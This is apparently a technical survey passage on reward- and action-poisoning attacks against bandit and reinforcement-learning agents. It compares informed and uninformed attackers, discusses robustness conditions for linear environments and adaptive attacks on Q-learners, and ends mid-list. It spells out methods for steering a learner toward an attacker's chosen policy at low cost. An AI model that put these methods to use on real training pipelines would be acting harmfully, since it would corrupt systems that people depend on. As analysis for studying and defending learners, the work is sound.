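Episodes have two steps, and poisoned rewards must lie between 0 and 1. A learner who starts in the first state and follows the target policy earns $0.25+0.25=0.5$. A learner who switches once and then stays earns the poisoned reward for switching plus 0.6. Even if the attacker sets that reward to 0, the total is 0.6, so switching still looks better. The attacker would have to set it below −0.1, which is outside the allowed range. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later devised a test that calculates the largest margin an attacker can create, and it gives −0.1 for this environment.

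If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone, lowering the reward for a non-target action can never hurt the attack. Since 0 is the lowest reward available, setting all non-target rewards to 0 works in every environment where some other choice of fixed rewards for those actions would work. The attacker can do this without knowing anything about the environment, so an uninformed attacker fails no more often than one who knows everything about it.

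The informed attacker still has two advantages. A smaller change may be enough on each deviation, and the attacker can tell in advance whether the attack can succeed. Liu and Lai note that an attacker who doesn't know the environment can't check this.

Liu and Lai also give a condition under which reward poisoning alone succeeds. At every step, the target action's reward must exceed, by at least a small margin, the number of steps remaining times the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards. This is equivalent to requiring the result of Rangi and colleagues' worst-case formula to stay above 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three-step example fails it, since 0.4 is less than $2\times0.6$, yet the attack still succeeds there by setting the non-target rewards to 0.

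### The rule about target actions

The impossibility result depends on a rule that the attacker never changes the reward of a target action in any state. Rangi and colleagues justify this rule with the familiar argument that changing target rewards makes the total cost grow linearly with $T$.

That reason applies only to states that the target policy visits. If every episode began in the first state, a learner who followed the target policy would never reach the second. The attacker could then lower the reward for staying in the second state almost to 0, and would have to make this change only when the learner deviated. Switching would earn almost nothing, and the attack would succeed with little total change to the rewards. The counterexample therefore rules out such attacks only if some episodes begin in the second state. The test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues accounts for this by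 protecting target rewards only in states that the target policy reaches.

Now suppose that half the episodes begin in each state. An attacker can raise the reward for staying in the first state at the first step from 0.25 to 0.36. The target policy then earns 0.61 from there, while a deviation whose reward is poisoned to 0 earns 0.6. The attack works, but the attacker changes the reward by 0.11 in half of all episodes. These changes add up to about 55,000 over a million episodes and 550,000 over ten million, plus the changes made when the learner deviates.

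Knowledge of the environment is valuable again here. An attacker who doesn't know the average rewards or transitions could set every target reward to 1 and every other reward to 0, which makes the target policy optimal in any environment. In this one, that changes the rewards by 0.75 on each step in the first state and 0.4 in the second, or about 1.15 million over a million episodes, roughly 21 times the informed attacker's 55,000. Unlike an excessive penalty, an excessive reward on target actions adds to the total change at almost every step, so it would make sense for the attacker to estimate the environment and reduce the changes over time.

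### Changing actions as well as rewards

Rangi and colleagues get around the limit by letting the attacker change actions too. When the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker sends the target action to the environment instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner attributes the outcome to the action it chose.

This removes the problem of later rewards, because the next state no longer depends on what the learner chooses. In the counterexample, a learner who tries to switch out of the first state stays there, gets 0, and then earns 0.25 by staying. The total is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 from following the target policy. Each deviation now loses the learner at least the smallest average reward of any target action, $\mu_\dagger$, so the number of changed actions and the total change to the rewards are both at most

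$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\sqrt T\,H^{\alpha}}{\mu_\dagger}\right)$$

With a regret of 1,000 and $\mu_\dagger=0.25$, the attacker changes at most 4,000 actions. If some target action earned only 0.01 on average, the limit would be 100,000. The proof doesn't cover target actions that earn nothing.

The attacker needs no estimates and has to know nothing about the environment except that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the white-box version, the attacker reports the target action's average reward minus $\epsilon$ instead of 0, and the bound has $\epsilon$ in place of $\mu_\dagger$. Since $\epsilon$ can't be larger than $\mu_\dagger$, knowing the environment doesn't improve the bound. Liu and Lai extended the combined attack to environments with several learners.

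No attack that works on every learner of this kind can do better than order $\sqrt T$. Rangi and colleagues show this using an algorithm from *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021). The algorithm still finds good policies if the total corruption grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

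## A direct comparison: changing actions instead of rewards

The comparisons for MDPs so far have been between upper bounds. In 2021, Liu and Lai measured attack costs directly, although their attackers changed actions instead of rewards. They ran an attacker who knew the environment and one who didn't against the same learners, and plotted both costs on the same chart.

In action poisoning, the attacker replaces the learner's chosen action before it reaches the environment, as in the combined attack of Rangi and colleagues, but does not change the resulting reward. The size of the attack is the number of actions the attacker changes.

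Since the environment still generates the reward, the attacker can only show the learner outcomes that some action really produces. Liu and Lai note in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) that this makes the attack harder than reward poisoning. It also makes knowledge of the environment more valuable, because the attacker has to find an action that is actually bad. An uninformed attacker who can change rewards, with or without changing actions too, can instead choose a penalty that is sure to be large enough.

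### The informed attacker

An attacker who knows the environment could swap two actions, sending the environment the target action when the learner picks the optimal one, and the optimal action when the learner picks the target. The learner would come to prefer the target action, but the attacker would then have to intervene on almost every step. The learner would lose no reward, because the environment would keep receiving the optimal action.

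Liu and Lai's white-box attack therefore leaves target actions alone. When the learner deviates, the attacker substitutes the worst available action with probability $\alpha$ and the target action otherwise. "Worst" means the lowest action value under the target policy at step $h$, written $Q^\dagger_h(s,b)$ for action $b$. With $V^\dagger_h(s)$ for the value of the target policy itself, every non-target action appears to be worth

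$$(1-\alpha)V^\dagger_h(s)+\alpha\min_b Q^\dagger_h(s,b)=V^\dagger_h(s)-\alpha\Delta_h(s)$$

where $\Delta_h(s)$ is the gap between the target action and the worst one. The target action is therefore the best choice at the last step of an episode, and working backwards gives the same result at every earlier step. Each deviation loses the learner at least $\alpha\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in any state at any step. A learner with regret $R$ can then deviate at most $R/(\alpha\Delta_{\min})$ times on average, so the informed attacker does best with $\alpha=1$.

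The attack needs a positive gap everywhere. In the two-state environment from the earlier sections, the target action earns 0.4 and the only alternative earns 1, so even an attacker that knows the environment has nothing worse to substitute. If there were a third action that earned 0.2, the attacker could substitute it for every deviation, and the learner would earn 0.2 less each time than with the target action. A regret of 1,000 would then allow at most 5,000 deviations. With $\alpha=0.1$, a deviation would earn 0.38 on average, a loss of 0.02, and the limit would rise to 50,000.

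The condition is harder to meet when several learners share an environment, because the target policy can be the worst outcome for one learner even if it suits the others. Liu and Lai proved in 2023 that in some of these environments, an attacker who changes only actions, and bases each change only on the current situation, cannot succeed with a sublinear amount of tampering, even with full knowledge.

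### Searching for the worst action

The black-box attack, LCB-H, starts without knowing the environment or the learner's algorithm. It has the same two options when the learner deviates, but the attacker has to estimate which action is worst. For every action in every state at every step, the attacker keeps an average of the returns that followed it and subtracts a confidence width:

$$L_h(s,a)=\hat Q_h(s,a)-\big(e(H-h)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N_h(s,a)}}$$

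Here $N_h(s,a)$ counts how often the environment has received $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $p$ is a small probability of failure. The attacker picks the non-target action with the lowest $L$ as the replacement. This is UCB used to find the worst action instead of the best. An untried action has an $L$ of minus infinity, so the attacker tries it first, and the attacker stops using an action once the data show that another is worse.

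The estimates need a correction because $Q^\dagger$ assumes that the learner follows the target policy after the substituted action, while the real learner may deviate again before the episode ends. The attacker corrects for this with importance weights, which make some episodes count more than others. With ten steps per episode and $\alpha=1/10$, each later step gets one of three weights:

- 1 if the learner took the target action
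- 10/9 if the learner deviated and the attacker sent the target action
- 0 if the learner deviated and the attacker sent the suspected worst action

The attacker multiplies the later rewards by the product of these weights. On a deviation, the weight averages $0.9\times10/9+0.1\times0=1$, so the estimate is right on average.

Liu and Lai therefore set $\alpha=1/H$, so the uninformed attacker gives up most of the attack's strength to get reliable estimates. The product over nine later steps is then at most $(10/9)^9\approx2.6$, and it stays below $e$ for episodes of any length. With $\alpha=1/2$ it could reach 512, and a few episodes could dominate the average. With $\alpha=1$ the attacker would never send the target action after a deviation, so it could learn nothing from an episode with a later deviation about how the target policy would have continued.

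### The two bounds

Both theorems limit the number of deviations, and so the number of changed actions, since the attacker intervenes only on deviations. Let $B(R)=R+2H^2\sqrt{R\log(1/p)}$, which is the regret plus an allowance for bad luck. The bounds are:

| Attack | Upper limit on changed actions |
|---|---|
| Environment known, $\alpha=1$ | $B(R)/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| Environment known, $\alpha=1/H$ | $H\,B(R)/\Delta_{\min}$ |
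| Environment unknown (LCB-H) | $H\,B(R_{\text{dyn}})/\Delta_{\min}+307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)/\Delta_{\min}^2$ |

The black-box bound has a factor of $H$ that the strongest white-box attack avoids, and a separate term for finding the worst action. Returns can be as large as $H$, so telling two actions apart takes on the order of $H^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$ trials. The attacker has to do this separately at each of the $H$ steps, and only one in every $H$ deviations provides a trial, so the separate term has a factor of $H^4$.

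The black-box bound also requires a stronger guarantee from the learner. LCB-H substitutes different actions as its estimates change, so the learner faces an environment that keeps changing. $R_{\text{dyn}}$ is the learner's dynamic regret, which compares it in each episode with the best policy for that episode. Many good algorithms have guarantees only for ordinary regret, which compares the learner with one fixed policy.

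Liu and Lai avoided this problem for one such algorithm, the UCB-H version of Q-learning introduced by Jin and colleagues. They proved directly that the number of actions LCB-H needs to change grows only like $\log T$, but the bound contains $H^{10}$.

### Curves that nearly coincide

The main experiment used a circular track of ten states, with five actions that moved the learner up to two places in either direction or left it where it was. Each action had some chance of taking the learner to a state other than the intended one. The average rewards came from the set 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and the researchers chose the target policy at random after ruling out the worst action. They ran a billion ten-step episodes against each of three learners: UCB-H, a variant called UCB-B, and UCBVI-CH, which plans with an estimated model of the environment.

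The white-box and black-box curves nearly coincided for all three learners, in both deviations and changed actions. The vertical axes of the published charts end at 200 million for UCB-H, 150 million for UCB-B and 60 million for UCBVI-CH, so the attackers changed at most 2% of the ten billion actions. The curves also matched in a second environment, a small maze in which the target policy avoided a profitable shortcut.

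However, the white-box attack on these charts is the version with $\alpha=1/H$. Both attackers send the target action on nine deviations out of ten, so the experiment measures only how much worse an attacker does when it has to search for the worst action. It leaves out the effect of setting $\alpha=1/H$, which an informed attacker doesn't have to do. According to the bounds, the strongest white-box attack would need a tenth as many changed actions for the same regret. The real difference could be even larger. In bandits, the number of times UCB pulls an inferior arm rises with the inverse square of the margin, so if these learners behave similarly, a margin ten times smaller could mean up to 100 times as many deviations.

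The theorem doesn't explain the close match either. Liu and Lai don't report $\Delta_{\min}$, but with a gap of 0.2 and $p=0.05$, the added term is

$$\frac{307\times10\times5\times10^4\times30.6}{0.2^2}\approx1.2\times10^{11}$$

This is about 12 times the number of steps in the run, so the theorem would hold even if the learner never took a target action. A larger gap wouldn't fix this. At the last step of an episode, the gap is the difference between two average rewards, which is at most 0.6 here, and even at 0.6 the term is about 13 billion. With a gap of 0.2, the run would have to be about 1,500 times longer before the term fell to 1% of the steps.

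Most of the excess comes from the confidence width, which allows for the worst possible spread of returns. At the first step of an episode, narrowing it to half of a 0.2 gap takes about 4 million trials of a single action in a single state. But the sum of ten yes-or-no rewards typically varies by no more than about 1.6, so roughly a thousand trials would usually be enough to estimate the average to within 0.05. If a learner deviated 50 million times, the attacker would get about 5 million trials, or 12,500 for each combination of state, step and non-target action. That is more than enough to find the worst action in practice, but far fewer than the proof requires. Liu and Lai suggest that inequalities that use the actual variance could tighten the bound.

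So a large extra term in a black-box bound is weak evidence that an uninformed attacker needs to change more, because the term may only reflect cases the proof had to cover. A small measured gap is also hard to interpret, because how small it looks depends on the length of the run and the scale of the chart. If LCB-H wasted a million changed actions while searching, the difference would take up 0.5% of the height of the UCB-H chart.

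### Shorter runs and stronger benchmarks

The gap is easier to see over a million rounds. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, compared the two kinds of attacker on bandits in which the learner sees some information about the current user before choosing one of ten arms. Besides artificial data, they used ratings of jokes from the Jester dataset and of films from MovieLens. LinUCB and LinTS are versions of UCB and Thompson sampling for this setting. The table gives the average number of deviations with the environment known and unknown:

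| Learner | Artificial data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-greedy | 17,900 / 26,600 | 28,300 / 60,900 | 19,900 / 64,700 |
| LinUCB | 19,000 / 83,900 | 88,300 / 124,700 | 30,900 / 112,600 |
| LinTS | 18,900 / 81,600 | 91,500 / 137,400 | 43,200 / 175,000 |

The learners deviated from the target arm between 1.4 and 4.4 times as often under the black-box attack as under the white-box one. Both attacks worked, with the learner choosing the target arm in about 83% of rounds in the worst case. For LinUCB, the upper bounds grow like $\log^2T$ for the white-box attack and $\log^3T$ for the black-box one. The extra factor of $\log T$ is about 14 at a million rounds, so here too the measured gap is smaller than the gap between the bounds. The black-box attacker did have one piece of inside information, a lower bound on how far the worst arm falls below the target.

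*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares a black-box attack with the strongest white-box attack. It studies actions that can take any value in a range, such as how far to move a vehicle. The black-box attacker can't try every action, so it repeatedly splits the range into smaller pieces and concentrates on those that seem worst. Whenever the agent deviates, the white-box attacker substitutes the worst action, and the black-box attacker substitutes its best guess at it.

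In the vehicle environment, after 700,000 training steps, the neural-network algorithm TD3 chose an action close enough to the target 99.6% of the time under the white-box attack and 99.1% under the black-box attack. For DDPG, another neural-network algorithm, the figures were 83.6% and 72.7%. Luo and colleagues report that the black-box attack did nearly as well as the white-box attack after a period of exploration. The attacker also had to change fewer actions to mislead TD3 than DDPG, which they attribute to TD3 coping better with a changing environment. If they are right, a learner that adapts well to change is easier to mislead when the attacker is still learning.

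Their theorem is again far too loose to predict these results. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its exploration term is at least 130 million for a run of one million steps in the vehicle environment. The proof also seems to have a gap. Because the attacker never sends the target action after a deviation, the estimates leave out any reward that follows a later deviation. They are therefore too low until the learner mostly follows the target policy, but the proof assumes they are correct on average. Liu and Lai's choice of $\alpha=1/H$ avoids this problem but weakens the attack.

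## Environments with linear structure: when neither attacker can succeed cheaply

Most of the attacks so far make one action look worse without affecting the others. That works when the learner keeps a separate estimate for every action, which isn't practical for a shop with millions of products. With that many options, a learner usually describes each one by a few features, such as a film's length or genre, and estimates the value of each feature. A bad rating for one long thriller then lowers its estimate for every long film and every thriller.

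### Three arms that protect each other

In a linear bandit, each arm has a known list of features $x_i$ and an average reward of $x_i\cdot\theta$, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. All arms share the weights $\theta$, and the learner has to find them. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, describe a bandit with three arms and true weights of (1, 1):

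| Arm | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 |
| First rival | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Second rival | (−1, 2) | 1 |

As usual, the attacker wants to leave the target's reward alone, so the second weight has to stay at 1 and only the first weight, $\alpha$, can change. The rivals then appear to earn $2+\alpha$ and $2-\alpha$. These add up to 4, so at least one rival appears to earn 2 or more, compared with 1 for the target.

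Changing the target's reward as well doesn't help much. The rivals' features add up to four times the target's, so their average reward is always twice the target's. The target can be the best arm only if its reward is negative. The attacker would have to subtract more than 1 from it in almost every round, or about a million in total over a million rounds. This is true even if the attacker knows the true weights.

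Without the second rival, the attack would be easy. Setting $\alpha=-2$ would make the first rival earn 0.

The attacker could still report a reward of 0 for both rivals, even though no weights produce those rewards. Ordinary UCB keeps a separate average for each arm, so the zeros would lower its estimates for the rivals, and the earlier bandit attacks would work. LinUCB, the version of UCB for bandits with features, fits one set of weights to all its data. If it mostly pulled the target, the target's genuine rewards would keep the second weight near 1, and one of the rivals would still have a higher estimated reward than the target.

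Protection depends on both the environment and a learner that uses its structure. An environment counts as attackable only if an attack with $o(T)$ cost works on every no-regret learner, so "not attackable" means that at least one such learner can resist.

### The largest margin an attacker can create

A linear MDP applies the same idea to environments with many states. Each state-action pair has a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and at step $h$ of an episode

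$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s')$$

where each $\mu_{h,i}$ is a probability distribution over next states. The value of an action under any fixed policy is then also a weighted sum of its features. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every state-action pair has a feature of its own, so that changing one reward leaves the others alone.

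Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether such an environment is attackable with a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. It looks for the poisoned weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ that give the target policy the largest possible lead:

$$\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

subject to

$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon,\qquad \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\qquad \|\theta^\dagger_h\|\le\sqrt d$$

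The first condition requires every target action to beat every alternative by at least $\epsilon$, and the second keeps the rewards of target actions unchanged. Both apply only in states the target policy reaches. The third limits the length of the weight vector, so poisoned rewards stay on roughly the same scale as genuine ones.

The theorem is that the environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*>0$. When episodes last one step, this reduces to the result Wang and colleagues had proved for linear bandits. In the three-arm example, the best choice is $\alpha=0$, where both rivals earn 2, so $\epsilon^*=-1$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call environments with $\epsilon^*\le 0$ intrinsically robust. The floor on rewards protected the two-state environment of Rangi and colleagues, whereas here the features alone can protect an environment.

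### Why the sign decides

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, an attacker who knows the environment can use the solution directly, replacing the reward with $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta^\dagger_h$ whenever the learner deviates. The learner then sees a consistent linear MDP in which the target policy is best and each episode with a deviation adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to its regret. As with the earlier attacks, the learner's regret limits how often it can deviate, so if its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, the attack cost is too.

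The other direction needs only one no-regret learner that resists attack when $\epsilon^*$ is negative. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which estimates action values by regression on the features and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions. Suppose an attack with only $o(T)$ tampering made it follow the target policy in almost every episode. It would then have about $T$ genuine records of target actions, so its estimates for those actions would approach the truth. Those estimates would also have to be at least as high as the ones for the alternatives, or it wouldn't keep choosing the target actions. But then the estimates would provide weights that satisfy the program with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if $\epsilon^*$ is negative.

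The argument is weaker at exactly $\epsilon^*=0$, because there it rules out only the attacks the program describes, which use one fixed set of poisoned weights.

The proof also fails to ensure that the limit on length is met. To meet it, the learner's estimated weights must have a length of at most $1/(2S)$, where $S$ is the number of states. The proof relies on regularisation that grows like $\sqrt t$ to keep them that short, but this isn't enough. With one state, one action, a single feature equal to 1 and a reward of 1, the limit is 0.5, but the estimate is about 0.96 after 10,000 episodes.

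None of this affects the three-arm example, where no weights of any length would preserve the target's reward and make it the best arm. It does matter without the second rival, because the attacker then needs $\alpha$ below −1, which makes the weight vector longer than $\sqrt2$, the program's limit for two features. The program would classify this bandit as robust, although LSVI-UCB does not restrict its weights to that limit. Requiring the learner to do so might repair the proof.

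### When a harsher penalty backfires

In an ordinary MDP with unbounded rewards, an attacker who knows almost nothing can choose a penalty so large that it is sure to work. Shared features can make such a penalty fail. Wang and colleagues suggest a variation on their example in which the second rival has features close to (−1, 0). If those features are (−0.9, 0), the two rivals appear to earn $2+\alpha$ and $-0.9\alpha$. Both are below the target's reward of 1 only if $\alpha$ is between −1.11 and −1. At $\alpha=-2$, the first rival appears to earn 0, but the second appears to earn 1.8, more than the target.

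If the target really earned 1.2, the range would be −1.33 to −1.2, which doesn't overlap the earlier one. The attacker therefore has to know the target's reward quite accurately before choosing the poisoned weights. The rivals' true rewards don't matter, because the true weights enter the program only through the target's reward.

In the first $T_1$ rounds of Wang and colleagues' black-box attack, the attacker replaces every reward with one computed from made-up weights that make the target the best arm. The learner then pulls the target most of the time, so the attacker sees the target's genuine rewards and can estimate them. The attacker next solves the program with the estimated reward. If the margin is positive, the attacker starts the real attack, which changes only the other arms' rewards.

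LinUCB's estimates still include the made-up rewards, so the attacker has to correct those estimates. The first time the learner pulls the target in the second stage, the attacker adds the accumulated difference to that single reward. After 10,000 pulls with an average difference of 0.2, the change is about 2,000, which would be impossible with bounded rewards.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the attack cost is

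$$T_1+\sqrt{T\,T_1}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}$$

The first term is the cost of replacing every reward in the first stage. The second comes from the rivals' made-up rewards, which stay in the learner's data and cause extra deviations later. The third comes from the error in the attacker's estimate, which is about $1/\sqrt{T_1}$. Since the target's genuine rewards don't quite match the poisoned weights, the learner receives slightly inconsistent data in almost every round. For $T=10^8$, the terms are:

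| $T_1$ | Replaced rewards | Leftover data | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

The best choice is $T_1=\sqrt T$, which makes the bound of order $T^{3/4}$.

This choice of $T_1$ is specific to LinUCB. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate some corrupted rewards, the best length for the first stage is about $T^{2/5}$ rounds, and the attack cost is of order $T^{4/5}$. The attacker doesn't know the environment but does need to know something about the learner to set $T_1$. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a single attack could work on every no-regret learner.

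### The same attack on a linear MDP

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the two stages to MDPs, where the attacker must also account for the rewards that follow each action. The attacker first uses only the features to compute weights that give every target action a higher value than its alternatives. It then converts these values into rewards by subtracting the expected value of the next state, which it estimates from the transitions seen so far. Once the estimates are accurate enough to guarantee a margin, the attacker fixes these rewards and waits for the learner to follow the target policy.

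The genuine rewards from those episodes show the target policy's true value. The attacker uses them to calculate how much better each alternative could plausibly be, then uses a second program to look for a penalty large enough to cancel that advantage without affecting any target action. If it finds one, the attacker applies it to all later deviations. On target actions, the learner gets the genuine reward plus a correction for the made-up rewards of the first stage. The attacker spreads this correction over many steps so that every reward stays between 0 and 1.

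For $T_1=\sqrt T$, the attack cost is at most of order

$$d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\;T^{3/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This depends on several conditions:

- Every episode starts in a set of "certified" states, and no action leads out of the set.
- The learner is of the UCRL type, meaning that it builds a model of the environment and acts on the most optimistic version that fits its data.
- The target policy's episodes are varied enough for the attacker's regressions.
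- The first stage reaches its margin within about $\sqrt{T_1}$ episodes, and the margins in both stages are of order $1/S$.
- There is an admissible schedule for the corrections, which keeps all rewards in range and their total at or below $HT_1$.
- After the switch, the learner's regret stays below a formula that depends on the leftover data and the attacker's estimation error.

The exponent $3/4$ follows from the last condition, which is an assumption. Wang and colleagues proved how LinUCB responds to corrupted data, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that the UCRL-type learner responds similarly.

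### A gap that grows with T

If a learner has regret of order $\sqrt T$, the bound for an attacker who knows the environment is also of order $\sqrt T$. At $T=10^8$, the leading terms are $10^4$ when the environment is known and $10^6$ when it is unknown, a ratio of 100. At $T=10^{12}$, the ratio is 1,000. For a single learner in an ordinary MDP with unbounded rewards, the two bounds differed only by a factor that hardly grew with $T$.

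The contrast depends on the learner. The modified LSVI-UCB in the theorem about $\epsilon^*$ has a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$, so even the informed attacker's bound against it is of order $T^{3/4}$.

These are upper bounds, and neither paper proves that an uninformed attacker has to change the rewards this much. Zuo's lower bounds for UCB showed that an attacker who doesn't know the average rewards of an ordinary bandit needs to change the rewards only slightly more than one who does, but Wang and colleagues leave a lower bound for linear bandits to future work. They also suggest that an attack with more than two stages, each improving on the last estimate, might need less total change.

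The other factors in the black-box bound are large too. With ten features, ten steps and 20 states, they multiply $T^{3/4}$ by 200,000. Over $T$ ten-step episodes, rewards between 0 and 1 can change by at most $10T$ in total, and the bound is larger than that until $T$ exceeds $10^{17}$.

Wang and colleagues ran both attackers against the same learners, using simulated bandits with 30 arms and ten features. Over 10,000 rounds, both attacks made LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination pull the target arm most of the time, but the black-box attack had a higher attack cost against each learner. Its cost rose almost linearly during the first stage, when the attacker was replacing every reward, and much more slowly afterwards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues implemented both kinds of attack for MDPs but don't quantify the difference in cost.

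### A failed test is not proof of safety

The black-box algorithm returns "non-attackable" if either stage fails to find a positive margin. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that an attack might still succeed if it used another set of states, drew on a wider class of poisoned rewards or changed over time.

The black-box test is also stricter than the program for an attacker who knows the environment, which covers only the states that the target policy visits. The black-box test's certified set must include every state that a deviation could lead to, and the target action must beat every other action in all of them. An environment can therefore have a positive $\epsilon^*$ and still fail the black-box test.

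More data won't always fix this. The penalty must not affect target actions, so it can act only through combinations of features that those actions never use. Episodes in which the learner follows the target policy contain no information about these combinations, so the attacker has to assume something close to the worst about them however long the first stage lasts. The required penalty may then exceed the limit.

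Even a correct negative $\epsilon^*$ applies to only one target policy. An attacker may accept any of several similar policies, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show how to search a set of such policies for the largest margin, provided all the policies in the set visit the same states.

### Testing the prediction on control tasks

Real control problems are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three standard simulations: Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot; MountainCar, a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; and Pendulum, which the learner has to swing upright. CTRL gives a different result on each run, so for each task they collected 100 versions with a positive $\epsilon^*$ and 100 without, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

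They judged every attack in two ways. The cost test fitted a straight line to the early part of the attack and checked whether the cumulative cost later fell below it. The behaviour test checked whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each test agreed with the prediction:

| Task | Attacker's goal | Predicted vulnerable: cost / behaviour | Predicted robust: cost / behaviour |
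|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | Stay at 90 degrees | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The sign of $\epsilon^*$ clearly predicted the outcome of these attacks. The results for vulnerable environments are more convincing, since one successful attack is enough to show that an environment is vulnerable. The "robust" results show only that one white-box attack failed, and that attack takes its poisoned rewards from the same program that had just found no winning solution. The experiment didn't test whether another attack would have worked.

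The cost test is also lenient. An attack would pass if its cost per episode fell by half and then stayed constant, even though its total cost would still grow linearly.

CTRL produced vulnerable versions of the same task on some runs and robust versions on others, so the label describes the learned features, not the task itself. The researchers stopped some runs early and tuned the settings by hand to collect enough examples of each kind. Some "robust" versions may therefore have been poorer descriptions of the task, which would have made any policy hard to teach.

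Another experiment added noise to the quantities in the program, using artificial linear MDPs. When $\epsilon^*$ was more than 0.1 from zero, noise in the rewards almost never changed the sign of $\epsilon^*$. When it was within 0.1 of zero, the share of correct answers fell from 94% at the lowest noise level to 60% at the highest. Noise in the transitions had no effect on the sign, but even a little noise in the features often reversed it.

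## Attackers who can read the learner's state

Most of the white-box attackers discussed so far knew the environment but did not use the learner's internal state. An attacker who can see the learner's estimates at each step can adjust the rewards in response. This can help far more than knowing that a bandit learner uses UCB, because in an MDP the attacker can use rewards to lead the learner to states it would otherwise rarely visit.

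Zhang and colleagues measured this advantage for a Q-learner, which updates a single entry of its Q-table after each step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left(r_t+\delta_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change to the reward, which can be at most $\Delta$ in either direction. The learner is $\epsilon$-greedy, so $\epsilon$ is now the probability of a random action. An adaptive attack chooses $\delta_t$ using the current table, while a non-adaptive attack uses only the state, the action and the next state. Both attackers know the environment and the learning algorithm, so comparing them shows how much seeing the table helps.

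The attack cost here is the number of rounds in which the table ranks a wrong action first in at least one state that the attacker cares about, even if the learner isn't in that state. It doesn't include the size of the changes.

### How large the changes must be

The running example is a row of five cells. The rightmost cell is the goal, and the learner starts next to it. The learner receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except in the leftmost cell, where it should keep moving left into the wall.

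In the leftmost cell, moving right is worth 0.385 under the true rewards. Bumping into the wall once and then moving right is worth $-0.1+0.9\times0.385=0.247$. The attacker has to reverse this gap of 0.139.

Adding $\Delta$ to every reward forever raises an entry in the table by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, and subtracting it lowers the entry by the same amount. Even an attacker who could raise one action and lower another this far would close a gap of only $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Let $G$ be the largest gap that the attacker has to reverse in any state. Every attack, adaptive or not, must eventually fail if

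$$\Delta<\frac{(1-\gamma)\,G}{2}$$

which is 0.0069 in the example. There is a second, sometimes lower threshold, which replaces $G$ with the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. Below it the learner ends up with its original optimal policy, as if nobody had interfered. In the example the two thresholds coincide.

In the other direction, a non-adaptive attack eventually succeeds if

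$$\Delta>\frac{(1+\gamma)\,G}{2}$$

or 0.132 in the example. Zhang and colleagues prove this by raising the values of target actions, lowering the values of the others, and working out which fixed rewards would produce that table. Between 0.0069 and 0.132 the theory is silent. (All these results assume a learning rate that shrinks over time and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state.) The adaptive attack has a threshold of its own with no general formula. In the example it is about 1, according to simulations.

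### Waiting for the learner to reach the wall

A fixed attack has to wait until the learner visits the leftmost cell. But the better the attack works in the other cells, the more reliably the learner moves right, away from that cell. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the learner randomly moves left on only 5% of steps.

From the start it takes 20 steps on average to get one cell to the left, another 400 to get to the next, and another 7,620 to reach the wall. The total is 8,040 steps, and each additional cell multiplies it by about 19. In a row of 12 cells the wait would be about 7 trillion steps. (The closed formula in the paper doesn't solve its own recursion and gives much smaller numbers, but the growth rate is the same.)

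This is the basis for the claim that non-adaptive attacks need exponential time. But Zhang and colleagues prove only that the time grows at most with the fifth power of the number of steps the learner needs to try everything. This upper bound doesn't rule out a faster fixed attack. If the learner's table starts at zero, for example, small negative rewards everywhere might make untried actions look best and draw the learner to the left early on.

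### Leading the learner there

The adaptive attack doesn't wait. It teaches the learner a series of temporary policies whose only purpose is to get it to the next state that needs attention. In the example it works like this:

1. The attacker starts with the target state farthest from the start, which is the leftmost cell, and adopts a temporary policy of moving left everywhere.
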